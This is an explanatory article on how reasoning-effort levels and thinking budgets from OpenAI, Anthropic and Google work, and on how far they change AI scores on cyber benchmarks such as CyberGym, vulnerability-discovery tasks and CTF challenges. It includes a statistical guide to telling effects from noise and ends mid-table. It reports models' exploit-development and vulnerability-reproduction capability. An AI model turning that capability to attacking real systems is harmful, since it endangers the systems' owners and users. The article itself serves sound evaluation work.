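# Reasoning-effort and thinking-budget settings in AI cyber benchmark results

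## What effort levels and thinking budgets control

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers or calls a tool. The vendor bills this text as output, measured in reasoning tokens, and usually hides the wording. Users can ask for more or less thinking in two ways. An effort level is a named setting, such as low, medium or high. A thinking budget caps the number of reasoning tokens in one request. OpenAI has used levels from the start, while Anthropic and Google began with budgets and later moved to levels. All three have since added levels and changed the default setting, and OpenAI and Google have also dropped levels on some newer models.

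### The vendors' controls

OpenAI introduced its effort parameter with the December 2024 developer release of its reasoning model o1, with the values `low`, `medium` and `high`. GPT-5 models also accepted `minimal`, which GPT-5.1 replaced with `none`, a value that turns reasoning off. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, lists the default as `medium` for every model before GPT-5.1 and `none` for GPT-5.1 itself. Changing the model name to GPT-5.1 in a script that omitted the setting therefore turned reasoning off. *GPT-5 の Reasoning.effort に何が指定できるか?*, a programmer's test of each value, found that the coding variant GPT-5.1-Codex still defaulted to `medium` and rejected `none`.

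OpenAI then added two higher levels. Models after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max accept xhigh, and GPT-5.6 (July 2026) accepts max. Support for the lowest level, none, varies. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol reject it, while GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept it. The default had returned to medium by GPT-5.5 and is still medium for GPT-5.6 and for the Sol and Luna models of the GPT-6 family. OpenAI also offers a separate pro mode on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, which does more work for a single answer and can be combined with any effort level, so the level alone does not determine how much computation even a single model uses.

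Starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic let developers turn on extended thinking and set a budget for it in tokens. It later added the effort parameter with Claude Opus 4.5, whose identifier carries the date 1 November 2025. LiteLLM's *Anthropic Effort Parameter*, the manual for a library that routes requests to many vendors, at one time listed Opus 4.5 as the only model to support the parameter, with high as the default. Opus 4.6 added a max level, which LangChain, another such library, recorded as exclusive to that model. Opus 4.7 added xhigh, between high and max.

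Adaptive thinking, introduced alongside effort, is a mode in which Claude determines for each request whether to think and for how long. Anthropic's current guide, *Effort*, recommends using effort to control this thinking wherever the mode is available. Adaptive thinking is replacing the manual thinking budget. According to third-party notes by spinchange, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still accept a manual budget, which Anthropic has marked for removal, while Opus 4.7 returns an error if given one. Opus 4.5 supports using effort and a manual budget together.

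Anthropic's default effort level was high until Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which default to medium. A request that doesn't set effort therefore runs one level lower on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has its own defaults. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* lists xhigh as the default for that model, although the API defaults to high.

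Google's Gemini 2.5 models took a thinking budget. Google Cloud's *Thinking* lists the range as 128 to 32,768 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 to 24,576 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If no budget was set, the model adjusted how much it thought, up to 8,192 tokens. A budget of zero turned thinking off on Flash but not on Pro. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) announced a thinking level in place of the token budget. At launch, Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* listed low and high levels, with medium to come later, and gave high as the default for Gemini 3 Pro.

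Google has since lowered the default for its Flash line from high in Gemini 3 Flash to medium in every main Flash model from 3.5 on. The table in Google's *Gemini thinking* runs up to Gemini 3.8 Flash and has no row for Gemini 4. It and the Google Cloud page differ on whether Gemini 3 Pro has two levels or three. They also conflict on Gemini 2.5 models, since one page lists levels for them and the other warns that sending a level causes an error. The two pages cover different interfaces to the same models, so the accepted values may depend on which interface a tester uses.

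| Vendor and control | Models | Values | Default | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, effort | o1 and later o-series | low, medium, high | medium | introduced December 2024 |
| | GPT-5 | minimal, low, medium, high | medium | minimal added |
| | GPT-5.1 | none, low, medium, high | none | minimal withdrawn, default lowered |
| | GPT-5.6 | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | max added |
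| | GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | none withdrawn |
| Anthropic, budget | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the 4.6 models | tokens per request | chosen by the developer | marked for removal on the 4.6 models, an error on Opus 4.7 |
| Anthropic, effort | Opus 4.5 | low, medium, high | high | introduced November 2025 |
| | Opus 4.6 | low, medium, high, max | high | max added |
| | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high | xhigh added |
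| | Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | default lowered |
| Google, budget | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 128 to 32,768 tokens | automatic, up to 8,192 | levels took its place from Gemini 3 |
| Google, level | Gemini 3 Pro | low, high (medium on Google Cloud) | high | introduced November 2025 |
| | Gemini 3.5 and 3.6 Flash | minimal, low, medium, high | medium | default lowered from Gemini 3 Flash |
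| | Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash | low, medium, high | medium | minimal withdrawn |

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, use other effort scales. Tinfoil, a company that hosts them, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 as always reasoning, with effort set to max by default. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models accept only low, medium and high effort.

### How a level works and how a budget works

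None of the three vendors defines a level as a number of tokens. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Google describes its levels as "relative allowances for thinking rather than strict token guarantees". OpenAI writes that the parameter guides the model on how much to think, and that at any level the model spends fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones.

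Claude's effort level is part of the input the model reads, as its effect on prompt caching shows. Prompt caching stores the computation for the opening of a prompt and reuses it when a later request opens the same way. Anthropic warns that changing the effort level between requests can make the stored computation unusable, because the level affects the prompt the model receives. OpenAI likewise tells developers to keep the request's effort value unchanged if they want to keep the cache, and provides a separate way to change effort mid-conversation. In gpt-oss, the three effort levels are explicitly part of the published format for prompts and replies. Training has probably taught the model to think longer at some levels than at others, and the model ends its own thinking in each request rather than being stopped by a counter.

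AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, the guide for Claude on Amazon's cloud, describes Claude as always thinking at high effort and above. But according to Anthropic's own guide, Claude can skip thinking at any effort level when a request in a loop of tool calls only processes a tool's output. Most requests in an agent's run are of that kind. Anthropic's effort parameter also affects every token in the response, not just thinking, and at lower levels Claude tends to make fewer tool calls.

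Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models at each of their effort levels on the same tasks, then compared costs only on the tasks that a model had solved at every level. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, moving from low to xhigh multiplied the mean cost by 2.51 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.04 for Claude Sonnet 5, even though both models could solve these tasks at low effort. Sun and colleagues conclude that effort behaves "more like a fixed multiplier on computation" than like an upper bound. Their figures cover the whole cost of a run, including the extra turns that a model takes at higher effort. They ran each agentic task only once per level, so the multipliers are averages and can't be used to predict the cost of a single task.

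Software outside the model enforces a strict thinking budget by counting the thinking tokens and intervening at the limit. *ThinkBit* (2026), a study of compressed models, used a version called budget forcing, which stops the thinking at a set token count and makes the model answer immediately. The uncompressed Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, scored 74.2% on a set of mathematics problems when forced to answer after 1,000 tokens and 90.0% after 16,000. Doubling the tokens to 32,000 without forcing an answer raised the score only to 90.2%.

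Forcing a model to answer when it reaches its thinking budget can matter more than the size of the budget. One heavily compressed version of the same model scored 41.4% with a forced answer at 16,000 tokens, but only 27.8% with 32,000 tokens and no forcing, because many of its traces never finished. Commercial vendors' output caps resemble the unforced case. Google describes its `max_output_tokens` parameter as a hard cutoff that doesn't change how the model allocates its thinking. A model that reaches the cutoff while still thinking stops and returns a truncated or empty reply, and the user still pays for the thinking. OpenAI's parameter of the same name works in much the same way, and OpenAI advises new users to leave at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together. By contrast, Google called Gemini 2.5's thinking budget a soft limit and warned that the total could vary.

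In their guides, the vendors don't give a typical token count for a level on any model, explain how training ties an amount of thinking to a label, or commit to keeping a level's meaning the same from one model to the next. OpenAI and Google both return the number of reasoning tokens with every response, so a tester can measure how many a setting used even though the reasoning text is hidden.

### Requested effort, realised thinking, caps and run limits

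Suppose a tester gives a model a capture-the-flag challenge, a security puzzle solved by recovering a hidden string. The harness, the software that gives the model its tools and returns their output, sends sixty requests before the model finds the string. Each request sets the requested effort to high and the per-request cap to 64,000 output tokens. The run limit, at which the harness would have ended the whole attempt, is two million tokens. Usage records later show that the realised thinking was 25,000 reasoning tokens across the sixty requests. The tester chose the effort, cap and limit, but the realised thinking is measured afterwards and can be very different from what those settings suggest.

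Other software can set or change the requested effort without the tester realizing it. Vercel's gateway translates one request format for many vendors. On Gemini 3 models, it converts its shared effort setting to low if the tester asks for low and to high for every other level, so a request for medium becomes high. Harness defaults can also differ between releases. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared two releases of Claude Code about a year apart, both running Claude Opus 5 on the same 45 tasks. The older release, which does not switch thinking on by default, produced a median of 0 reasoning tokens per attempt and passed 34 tasks. A control run of the newer release produced a median of 5,927 and passed 35. The scores were close, but a report that named only "Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code" would not show whether the model had used thinking.

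A model may use far fewer tokens than its cap allows, and models with the same cap can use very different amounts. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) gave three models the same allowance of 64,000 output tokens per query. Claude Opus 4.8, running at xhigh, used a median of 289 tokens, while Qwen 3.6-27B used 16,444 and Kimi K2.6 used 20,184, about seventy times as much as Claude.

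Raising the effort setting or thinking budget does not reliably increase a model's output in proportion. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests scientific judgement in agents that run their own experiments, gave several models their highest setting. Gemma wrote about ten times as many tokens with thinking on, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a 32,000-token thinking budget wrote only 1.5 times as many as before, and Muse at xhigh only 1.3 times. In robot-control tasks, *OpenRUA* (2026) recorded a median of 90 output tokens per turn for GPT-6 Astra at medium effort and 122 at high.

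Higher effort can use up a run's limits sooner, because thinking counts toward them. In *SciResearch-Eval* each episode had a budget of 600,000 input tokens. Claude Opus at max effort reached it in 33 of 198 episodes and then failed to submit its results in the final turn. Its long reasoning stayed in the conversation and counted as input again on every later turn. A score from such an episode reflects the limit as well as the effort. Anthropic also offers a task budget, which covers a whole run but is advisory. It sets a token target for Claude and leaves the model to pace itself.

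### One model under a 32,000-token and a 4,000-token budget

The clearest case of a thinking budget making no difference comes from robotics. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write control programs for simulated robots in five tasks, such as hanging up a wrench and plugging in a USB-C connector. The agent wrote a first program, read a report on the robot's performance, and revised the program twice. Claude Opus 5 did 25 runs with a thinking budget of 32,000 tokens and 25 with a budget of 4,000, which the results table labels "high" and "low".

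The sessions were similar under both budgets. The median session that wrote a first program used 17,800 thinking tokens under the large budget and 18,600 under the small one. For revisions, the medians were 21,200 and 15,400. Sessions could exceed the small budget of 4,000 tokens because the budget applies to each request separately, and a session ran to about forty turns. Opus 5 thought for a median of 420 tokens per turn under the large budget, about 1% of the cap, and 387 under the small one, about 10% of the cap, so the caps rarely limited its thinking.

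After checking the logs, Chen and colleagues treated the "low", "high" and "xhigh" rows as three samples of one model, not as a sweep of reasoning effort. The "xhigh" row had no budget at all. Before any revision, "low" had a higher success rate than "high", at 57% to 41%. After two revisions "high" led by 81% to 74%, which a reader could easily mistake for a benefit of more thinking. On Chen and colleagues' reading, the 16-point gap between the first programs is due to chance and differences in the runs, not to the budgets.

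The comparison has weaknesses as an experiment on budgets. Chen and colleagues set the budget through an environment variable in Claude Code and left the effort level to each machine's own settings. The logs recorded an effort level for only 13% of the sessions under the large budget and 12% under the small one, and in those sessions it was xhigh. The remote machines recorded no level. If Opus 4.7 already rejects manual budgets, as reported in spinchange's notes, Claude Code may not have passed the number on to Opus 5 in a form that limited its thinking, which could also explain the null result. The published figures don't show whether the cap was too loose or never applied, and in either case "low" describes the budget requested, not how much the model thought.

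This isn't a cyber task either. Agents on hacking challenges also tend to work in many short turns, running a command and reading its output, so a per-request budget could easily go unused. But a challenge that requires one long deduction, such as breaking a cipher, might need far more than 4,000 tokens in a single request, and the cap would then limit the agent's reasoning.

Thinking budgets can change scores in other tasks. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested teams of models that hold different pieces of information about a bomb and must work out together how to act on it. Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of 216 episodes with thinking off, in 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 thinking tokens, and in 59.7% with no cap. The cap was nearly the same as the one in the robotics study, and removing it almost doubled the score. The effect of a 4,000-token budget depends on how much the model would otherwise have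 thought in one request, which can't be determined from the budget alone.

### Why "high" is not a common unit

The position of "high" on the effort scale varies by model. It was the top level on o1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and it is the top level on Gemini 3.8 Flash. On Claude Opus 5.5, it is the third of five levels, below xhigh and max. In tests of the open-weight GLM-5.2 by Sun and colleagues, it was the lowest level at which the model reasoned at all.

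Token counts differ just as widely between models set to the same level. *The Endless Exam* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical constructions, ran three models at high effort through 69 evaluations each, with code and web access. OpenAI's Astra used about 181,000 reasoning tokens in all, OpenAI's Luna about 425,000, and Claude Opus 5.5 at least 668,000. Luna used more than twice as many as Astra, even though OpenAI uses the same level names for both. The gap was wider in the robotics study at xhigh, where GPT-6 Astra used a median of 3,400 thinking tokens to write a first program and Claude Opus 5 used 30,800. The Opus figure comes from the row labelled xhigh, but the logs confirm that level for only 64% of the Opus sessions, and the two models ran in different harnesses.

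Models at different effort settings can also produce similar amounts of output. In *SciResearch-Eval*, Qwen3.8 at its default setting wrote a median of 70,000 tokens per episode, close to the 76,000 that Claude Opus wrote at max. Comparing the two at these settings would therefore give Claude little advantage in output length.

These counts are only a rough measure, because vendors divide text into tokens differently and agent software reports thinking differently. *OpenRUA*, for example, had to estimate how Claude Code's output was spread over turns. Differences of a few per cent between vendors are therefore not meaningful, but threefold or tenfold differences are too large for these inconsistencies to explain.

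Vendors acknowledge that the same effort label can mean different things in different versions of their models. Anthropic states that Claude Sonnet 5.5's levels are calibrated differently from Sonnet 5's, so the same level produces a different amount of thinking, and it rates Sonnet 5 at medium as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high. For several other recent models, it tells developers to retest all the levels rather than carry a setting over. OpenAI advises anyone moving from GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 to try both the old level and the one below it. When two versions are compared at "high", part of any difference between their scores may therefore come from a change in the amount of thinking.

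OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows performance across effort levels as a curve, where OpenAI would previously have reported a single score. The curve does not make the effort labels equivalent, but it lets readers see how much a model's result depends on the effort level chosen.

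## How far cyber scores move with the setting

Most published experiments that vary reasoning effort on cyber tasks are small. The clearest effect is on CyberGym, a benchmark of real software flaws, where GPT-5's success rate rose from 7.7% at minimal effort to 22.0% at high. In other experiments, changing the setting usually moved scores by about ten percentage points or less, sometimes downwards, on task sets too small to rule out chance.

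### Thinking on and off in CyberGym

CyberGym contains 1,507 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, found in 188 open-source projects. In the main task, an agent reads a short description of a vulnerability and the source code from before the fix, then writes an input that triggers the vulnerability. This input, known as a proof of concept, must crash the unfixed program but not the fixed one. The work is closer to a security researcher's than to a capture-the-flag (CTF) player's, because there is no flag to recover and the median codebase has about 387,000 lines.

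*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared thinking on and off on a random 300 of these tasks, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the open-weight Qwen3-235B-A22B. Thinking raised both models' reproduction rates by 2 to 3 points. The paper also counted inputs that crashed the fixed program, since such a crash exposes either an incomplete fix or a separate flaw. Thinking lowered Claude's rate of these crashes by 2.0 points, or six tasks. That drop reflects only a handful of events, because the crashes are rare. Without thinking, Claude produced one on only 2.2% of the full benchmark.

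The revised *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) added two models and gave exact scores for the same kind of comparison. All models ran in OpenHands, a general coding agent, with a limit of 100 iterations per task. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen's score from 2.7% to 4.7%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 14.3% to 17.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 17.7% to 19.3%. GPT-5's reasoning can't be turned off, so it was tested at minimal and high effort instead, and its score nearly tripled between the two. At minimal effort, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, an older model without reasoning that scored 9.4% on the full benchmark. At high effort, GPT-5 had the best score in the study.

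Claude and GPT-5 ran with different kinds of thinking settings, so these numbers don't establish that thinking helps GPT-5 much more than it helps Claude. Claude had a budget of 2,048 tokens per request, about half the smaller budget in the robotics study described earlier. GPT-5 ran at high effort, a level with no fixed number of tokens. Claude might have gained more with a larger budget.

The thinking runs also had a higher output cap, with Claude and Qwen allowed 4,096 tokens per response instead of 2,048. Claude could use any unused part of its thinking budget for commands and code. Wang and colleagues also disabled Claude's tool-use feature in both conditions, because these two Claude models think only in reply to a user's message, not while processing a tool's output. Both conditions therefore differ from how most people would run Claude as an agent.

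Wang and colleagues did not compare effort settings for OpenAI's o-series or for Gemini. They ran o4-mini only at medium effort, where it scored 2.5%, partly because it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off.

### Telling an effect from noise

A gain of 2 or 3 points on 300 tasks could easily be chance. If a model attempts each of *n* tasks once and solves a share *p* of them, the standard error, or typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). That is about 1.9 points for a 12% solve rate on 300 tasks, and about 7.7 points for a 60% solve rate on 40 tasks, the size of the widely used CTF benchmark Cybench.

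When comparing two settings, each score has its own standard error. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, which is about 11 points on the 40 tasks and 2.7 on the 300. By convention, a difference has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so an effort effect would have to exceed 21 points on the 40 tasks and about 5 on the 300.

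Assuming one attempt per task, GPT-5's gain of 14.3 points on CyberGym is about five standard errors. The other three models gained between 0.5 and 1.3 standard errors. Pooled, those three had 124 successes with thinking and 104 without, out of 900 attempts each, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors. Thinking may well have helped all three, since all three scores rose, but the pooled difference could also be due to chance.

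This calculation overstates the uncertainty because the model attempted the same tasks at both settings. The model usually fails very hard tasks and solves very easy ones at every setting, so these tasks add to the standard error without giving any information about the setting's effect. A paired test counts only the tasks whose outcome changed. If the setting has no real effect, each of these tasks is equally likely to have been gained or lost at the higher setting. McNemar's test divides the net gain, *g* − *l*, by √(*g* + *l*), where *g* is the number of tasks gained and *l* is the number lost. A result above about 2 is unlikely to be chance.

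Suppose a model solves 24 of 40 tasks at low effort and 28 at high. If the runs are treated as independent, the difference is 0.9 standard errors. Pairing the results by task doesn't change this if high effort gained 12 tasks and lost 8 that low effort had solved. If it gained 5 and lost 1, the paired difference is 1.6 standard errors. With so few changed tasks, an exact binomial test is safer than the standard-error formula. Reaching the conventional 5% threshold on that test takes at least six gains, even with no losses.

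Sun and colleagues report a real example from outside security. Moving from low to medium effort gave a model called Inkling a net gain of 16 questions. At medium, it failed all four attempts on five questions it had solved at low, so it must have gained 21 others. McNemar's test gives a z-score of 3.1 for this change, which is a strong result. If the same net gain had come from 61 gains and 45 losses, the z-score would be only 1.6. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a report states only the net gain.

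On CyberGym, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rates correspond to 43 successes without thinking and 52 with it, a net gain of nine. If thinking gained 13 tasks and lost 4, a split that lopsided would occur by chance slightly less than 5% of the time. If it gained 29 and lost 20, that figure would be about 25%. GPT-5's increase from 23 successes to 66 would be statistically significant regardless of how many tasks were solved in both runs. Even if it had lost all 23 original successes, McNemar's test would give a z-score of 4.6.

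Pairing removes the differences between tasks, but an agent's results can still vary widely between runs of the same task. In *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent reproduced 56 of 100 Linux kernel vulnerabilities in one run. Repeated runs with the same model and effort setting brought the total to 64. A tester who reruns only the failures at a higher effort level will therefore see some of them succeed even if the effort makes no difference. A fair comparison requires rerunning every task at both levels.

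Running each task several times reduces this variability. The tester averages the attempts to get each task's success rate at each level, takes the difference between levels for each task, and divides the standard deviation of those differences by √*n* to get the standard error. This extends the idea behind McNemar's test to success rates between 0 and 1.

Both methods assume that tasks are independent, but tasks from the same program often aren't. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) drew 60 vulnerability-discovery tasks from 16 programs. Across seven models combined, agents passed every task from two programs and 6% of the tasks involving an SQL parser. Sixty tasks clustered this much provide less information than sixty unrelated ones, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formulas give.

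### Vulnerability discovery and kernel bugs

*SWE-Test* also contains one of the few cyber comparisons of named effort levels. Its tasks test whether an agent can work out what input will make a program take a particular branch in its code, a skill that finding vulnerabilities depends on. Shi and colleagues found the target branches with a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of mutated inputs, so each branch is known to be reachable. In one mode the agent had only the source code, and in the other it could also use a checker to see how close its input had come to the branch.

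Shi and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in Claude Code at three effort levels, with one attempt per task and a 24-hour limit. With the checker, it passed 15 of 60 tasks (25.0%) at low effort, 17 (28.3%) at medium and 23 (38.3%) at high. Without the checker, it passed 4, 2 and 11. The gains from low to high effort are about 1.6 standard errors with the checker and 2.0 without it, if the runs are treated as independent. With the checker, most of the improvement came after the agent had found the right function. Runs that reached that function but not the branch fell from 32 to 23, while the number that never reached the function barely changed.

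How strongly the sweep supports an effect of effort depends on how much thinking GLM-5.1 does by default. The two gains are similar in size and in the same direction, which suggests a real effect. Shi and colleagues also ran the model at its default effort for their main results, and that run passed 14 tasks with the checker and 1 without, fewer than at any of the three named levels. If the default is the same as high, two runs at the same level differed by nine tasks in one mode and ten in the other, which is more than the whole apparent effect of effort. If the default involves less thinking than low, the runs are consistent with a real effect.

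The harness affected scores more than the effort level did. At default effort and with the checker, GLM-5.1 scored 23.3% in Claude Code and 1.7% in Terminus 2, a generic harness.

The kernel study changed the model and the effort level together, so its scores don't isolate the effect of effort. Pu and colleagues gave the agent the patch that fixed each bug and up to ten hours to write a program that crashed the unfixed kernel. GPT-5.1 Codex Max at xhigh effort, listed as "XHigh" in their results, scored 56%, and GPT-5.1 Codex at medium effort, listed as "Medium", scored 47%. The XHigh runs were also faster and cheaper, averaging 19 minutes and $4.02 against 34 minutes and $4.66. Within one model, higher effort usually raises the cost, so the difference between the models probably explains a good part of the result.

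### Capture-the-flag challenges

The evidence for an effect is weaker on CTF challenges. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) varied effort for three models on reverse-engineering challenges from NYU-CTF, a benchmark built from competition problems. In these challenges, the player has to work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source. The study used the D-CIPHER harness, in which one model instance plans and others carry out the commands. The standard limits were $3 and 30 rounds of planning per challenge, and each challenge got one attempt.

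Claude Opus 4.7 solved 51.7% of the challenges at low effort, 48.3% at high and 44.8% at xhigh. GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5 both did worse at medium than at their baseline setting. At their highest setting, Codex rose from its baseline of 24.1% to 34.5%, and GPT-5 from 36.4% to 43.6%. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the effect of effort is "non-monotonic and model-specific", and that low effort is best for Opus on these challenges.

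The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The Opus scores match 30, 28 and 26 solves out of 58 challenges, or half those numbers out of 29, so each step down is only one or two challenges. The whole fall from low to xhigh is at most 0.7 standard errors, and the gains for Codex and GPT-5 are about 1.2 and 0.8 standard errors. The shapes of the curves are also weak evidence. If effort had no effect, three scores would steadily rise or fall a third of the time and form a peak or dip in the middle the rest of the time.

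GPT-5 gained 7.2 points in this CTF study and 14.3 points on CyberGym. The CTF result has a standard error of about 9 points, so it is compatible with no effect and also with one as large as CyberGym's.

A run limit can change a CTF score as much as most of these effort settings did. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) scored the same DeepSeek v4 Flash runs on a hard variant of Cybench under two cost caps. The score was 76.1% with a cap of $0.80 and 86.4% with the full $2.10. Because the runs were the same, run-to-run variation doesn't affect the comparison, and a higher cap could only add solves. The study lists GPT-5.5 at default effort and at high effort as separate entries on BOTS v1, a defensive exercise.

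Studies of maximum output length should also be kept separate from effort sweeps, because the cap only cuts responses off. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025) examined this limit on CTFTiny, a lightweight CTF benchmark. Several of its baseline models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, aren't reasoning models, so a higher limit allows them longer answers but adds no hidden thinking.

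### OpenAI's curves for GPT-5.6

In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI replaced single scores with curves. The card charts five sets of cyber tasks, which cover CTF challenges, attacks on web applications, exploit development and vulnerability discovery. The sets have different scoring rules. V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, appear in several of the sets.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success | Attempts and limits |
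|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal CTF set | 63 public challenges | recovering the flag | not stated |
| CVE-Bench | 34 of the 40 web-application vulnerabilities | finding and exploiting the flaw without the source code | average over 3 attempts |
| ExploitBench | 41 known V8 vulnerabilities | share of 16 capabilities shown, up to running arbitrary code | capabilities combined over 5 attempts |
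| ExploitGym | 869 known vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | a working exploit that uses the intended flaw | separate results for 2-hour and 6-hour limits |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 183 vulnerabilities in V8 and SpiderMonkey | an input that triggers the flaw, written from limited information | success rate for a single attempt |

The charts for ExploitGym and SEC-Bench Pro plot score against the number of output tokens, so a reader can compare two models at the same token count, whatever their effort labels mean. The cost at that count may still differ because prices per token differ.

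The card's text gives only one score for these five benchmarks, 96.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the CTF set; the rest appear only in charts. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi describes Sol's curve on CVE-Bench as reaching 80% quickly and then passing 90%, its curve on ExploitBench as rising past 70% with no clear sign of levelling off, and scores on ExploitGym as also climbing quickly. On this reading, extra effort continues to raise scores on exploit development after it has mostly stopped raising them on the web-application tasks. Because these are descriptions of charts, they show the shape of the curves better than the difference in score between any two effort levels.

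OpenAI's launch figures reduce the curves to single scores. Penligent, a security vendor, copied them into a table that lists Sol at 73.5% on ExploitBench, 33.7% on ExploitGym and 71.2% on SEC-Bench Pro, without stating the effort level. The same table lists Sol at 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro in Ultra, a mode that lets the model start sub-agents. That gain of 3.1 points on 183 tasks is about 0.7 standard errors, and any effect of extra thinking can't be separated from the effect of the sub-agents.

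ExploitBench's curve is hard to compare with the others because the benchmark counts a capability if the model demonstrates it in any of five attempts. A model that achieved arbitrary code execution once in five attempts at low effort and every time at high effort would get the same score at both settings. CVE-Bench averages over attempts, so its score would rise.

*How good is GPT-5.6 for cybersecurity*, from a second security vendor, MindFort, also reports that scores rose with effort. Sol's score on the NexBench benchmark increased as testers gave it more room to plan and use tools, reaching 61 at the highest effort. The extra room for tool use suggests that the run limit may have changed too, so this result is stronger evidence that effort raises scores than of how much it raises them.

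### Why a saturated benchmark hides the effect

An effort setting can't raise a score that is already at its maximum. OpenAI built its current CTF set because models had solved most of the challenges in the old one. It chose 63 challenges that GPT-5.3 Codex rarely solved even with a lot of computation. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 96.7% on this harder set, so it can improve by only about two challenges. If its scores at xhigh and max are almost the same, the extra thinking could still be useful for hacking. Scores at lower effort settings can still be informative, because a model that needs effort to solve these challenges will lose points when it has less.

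*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 at all five effort levels on two ordinary software engineering tasks, after confirming that each level reached Anthropic's servers as a distinct request. Neither task's score changed with effort. On the first task, Opus passed 5 of 5 checks at every level, while the cost rose from $1.00 at low to $4.79 at max. Because Opus already had full marks at the default level, the paper does not conclude that effort doesn't matter.

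Older CTF benchmarks have the same weakness. On 27 easy challenges from picoCTF, a competition for school students, Benkraouda and colleagues found that four prompt styles all gave average solve rates between 85% and 88%. On the harder NYU-CTF challenges, the choice of prompt moved the same models' scores by 7 to 12 points. Opus 4.7 could produce 7.4% of the picoCTF flags from the descriptions alone, so memory may contribute to the high scores there, and a model doesn't need to think longer about a challenge when it remembers the answer.

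Cybench is close to saturation as well. *CT0* (2026), a study of a small security-trained model, reports that the strongest models solve more than 80% of 33 Cybench challenges when given three attempts at each. Scores reach the ceiling sooner with several attempts, because one success is enough. Irregular, a security lab that tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, found that both Sol and GPT-5.5 solved all 22 of its medium and hard "atomic" challenges at least once, but Sol's average success rate on the challenges about evading detection was only 56%. If effort settings were compared on these challenges by whether each was solved at least once, there would be no difference between them, even though their average success rates could differ by many points.

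Tasks that are too hard, like those that are too easy, show little about the effect of the setting. On CyberGym, Qwen reproduced about 8 of the 300 flaws (2.7%) without thinking, and it failed to reproduce 286 even with thinking. The most useful tasks are those a model solves some of the time. A tester can find them with a pilot run, but should then measure both effort levels in new runs. If a low-effort pilot also serves as the low-effort score, tasks that failed by bad luck will make the higher level look better than it is.

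### The measured effects side by side

The table lists every comparison above that has scores for two settings, except the kernel study, which also changed the model. The last column is the change divided by its standard error. This calculation treats the two runs as independent and assumes one attempt per task where the source doesn't give the number of attempts. Comparing the runs task by task could make some of these effects look stronger. Only GPT-5's change on CyberGym is clearly larger than chance would produce.

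| Source | Model and settings | Tasks and set-up | Scores | Change in points | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerability reproduction** | | | | | |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5, minimal to high | 300 CyberGym tasks, OpenHands, 100 iterations | 7.7% to 22.0% | +14.3 | 5.0 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off to on | same, higher output cap with thinking | 14.3% to 17.3% | +3.0 | 1.0 |
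| | Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off to on | same, higher output cap with thinking | 17.7% to 19.3% | +1.6 | 0.5 |
| | Qwen3-235B-A22B, thinking off to on | same, higher output cap with thinking | 2.7% to 4.7% | +2.0 | 1.3 |
| **Vulnerability discovery** | | | | | |
| Shi and colleagues | GLM-5.1, low to high | 60 tasks with a checker, Claude Code, 24 hours, 1 attempt | 25.0% to 38.3% | +13.3 | 1.6 |
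| | GLM-5.1, low to high | same tasks without the checker | 6.7% to 18.3% | +11.6 | 2.0 |
| Penligent, from OpenAI's figures | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard to Ultra | 183 SEC-Bench Pro tasks, sub-agents in Ultra | 71.2% to 74.3% | +3.1 | 0.7 |
| **Capture-the-flag** | | | | | |
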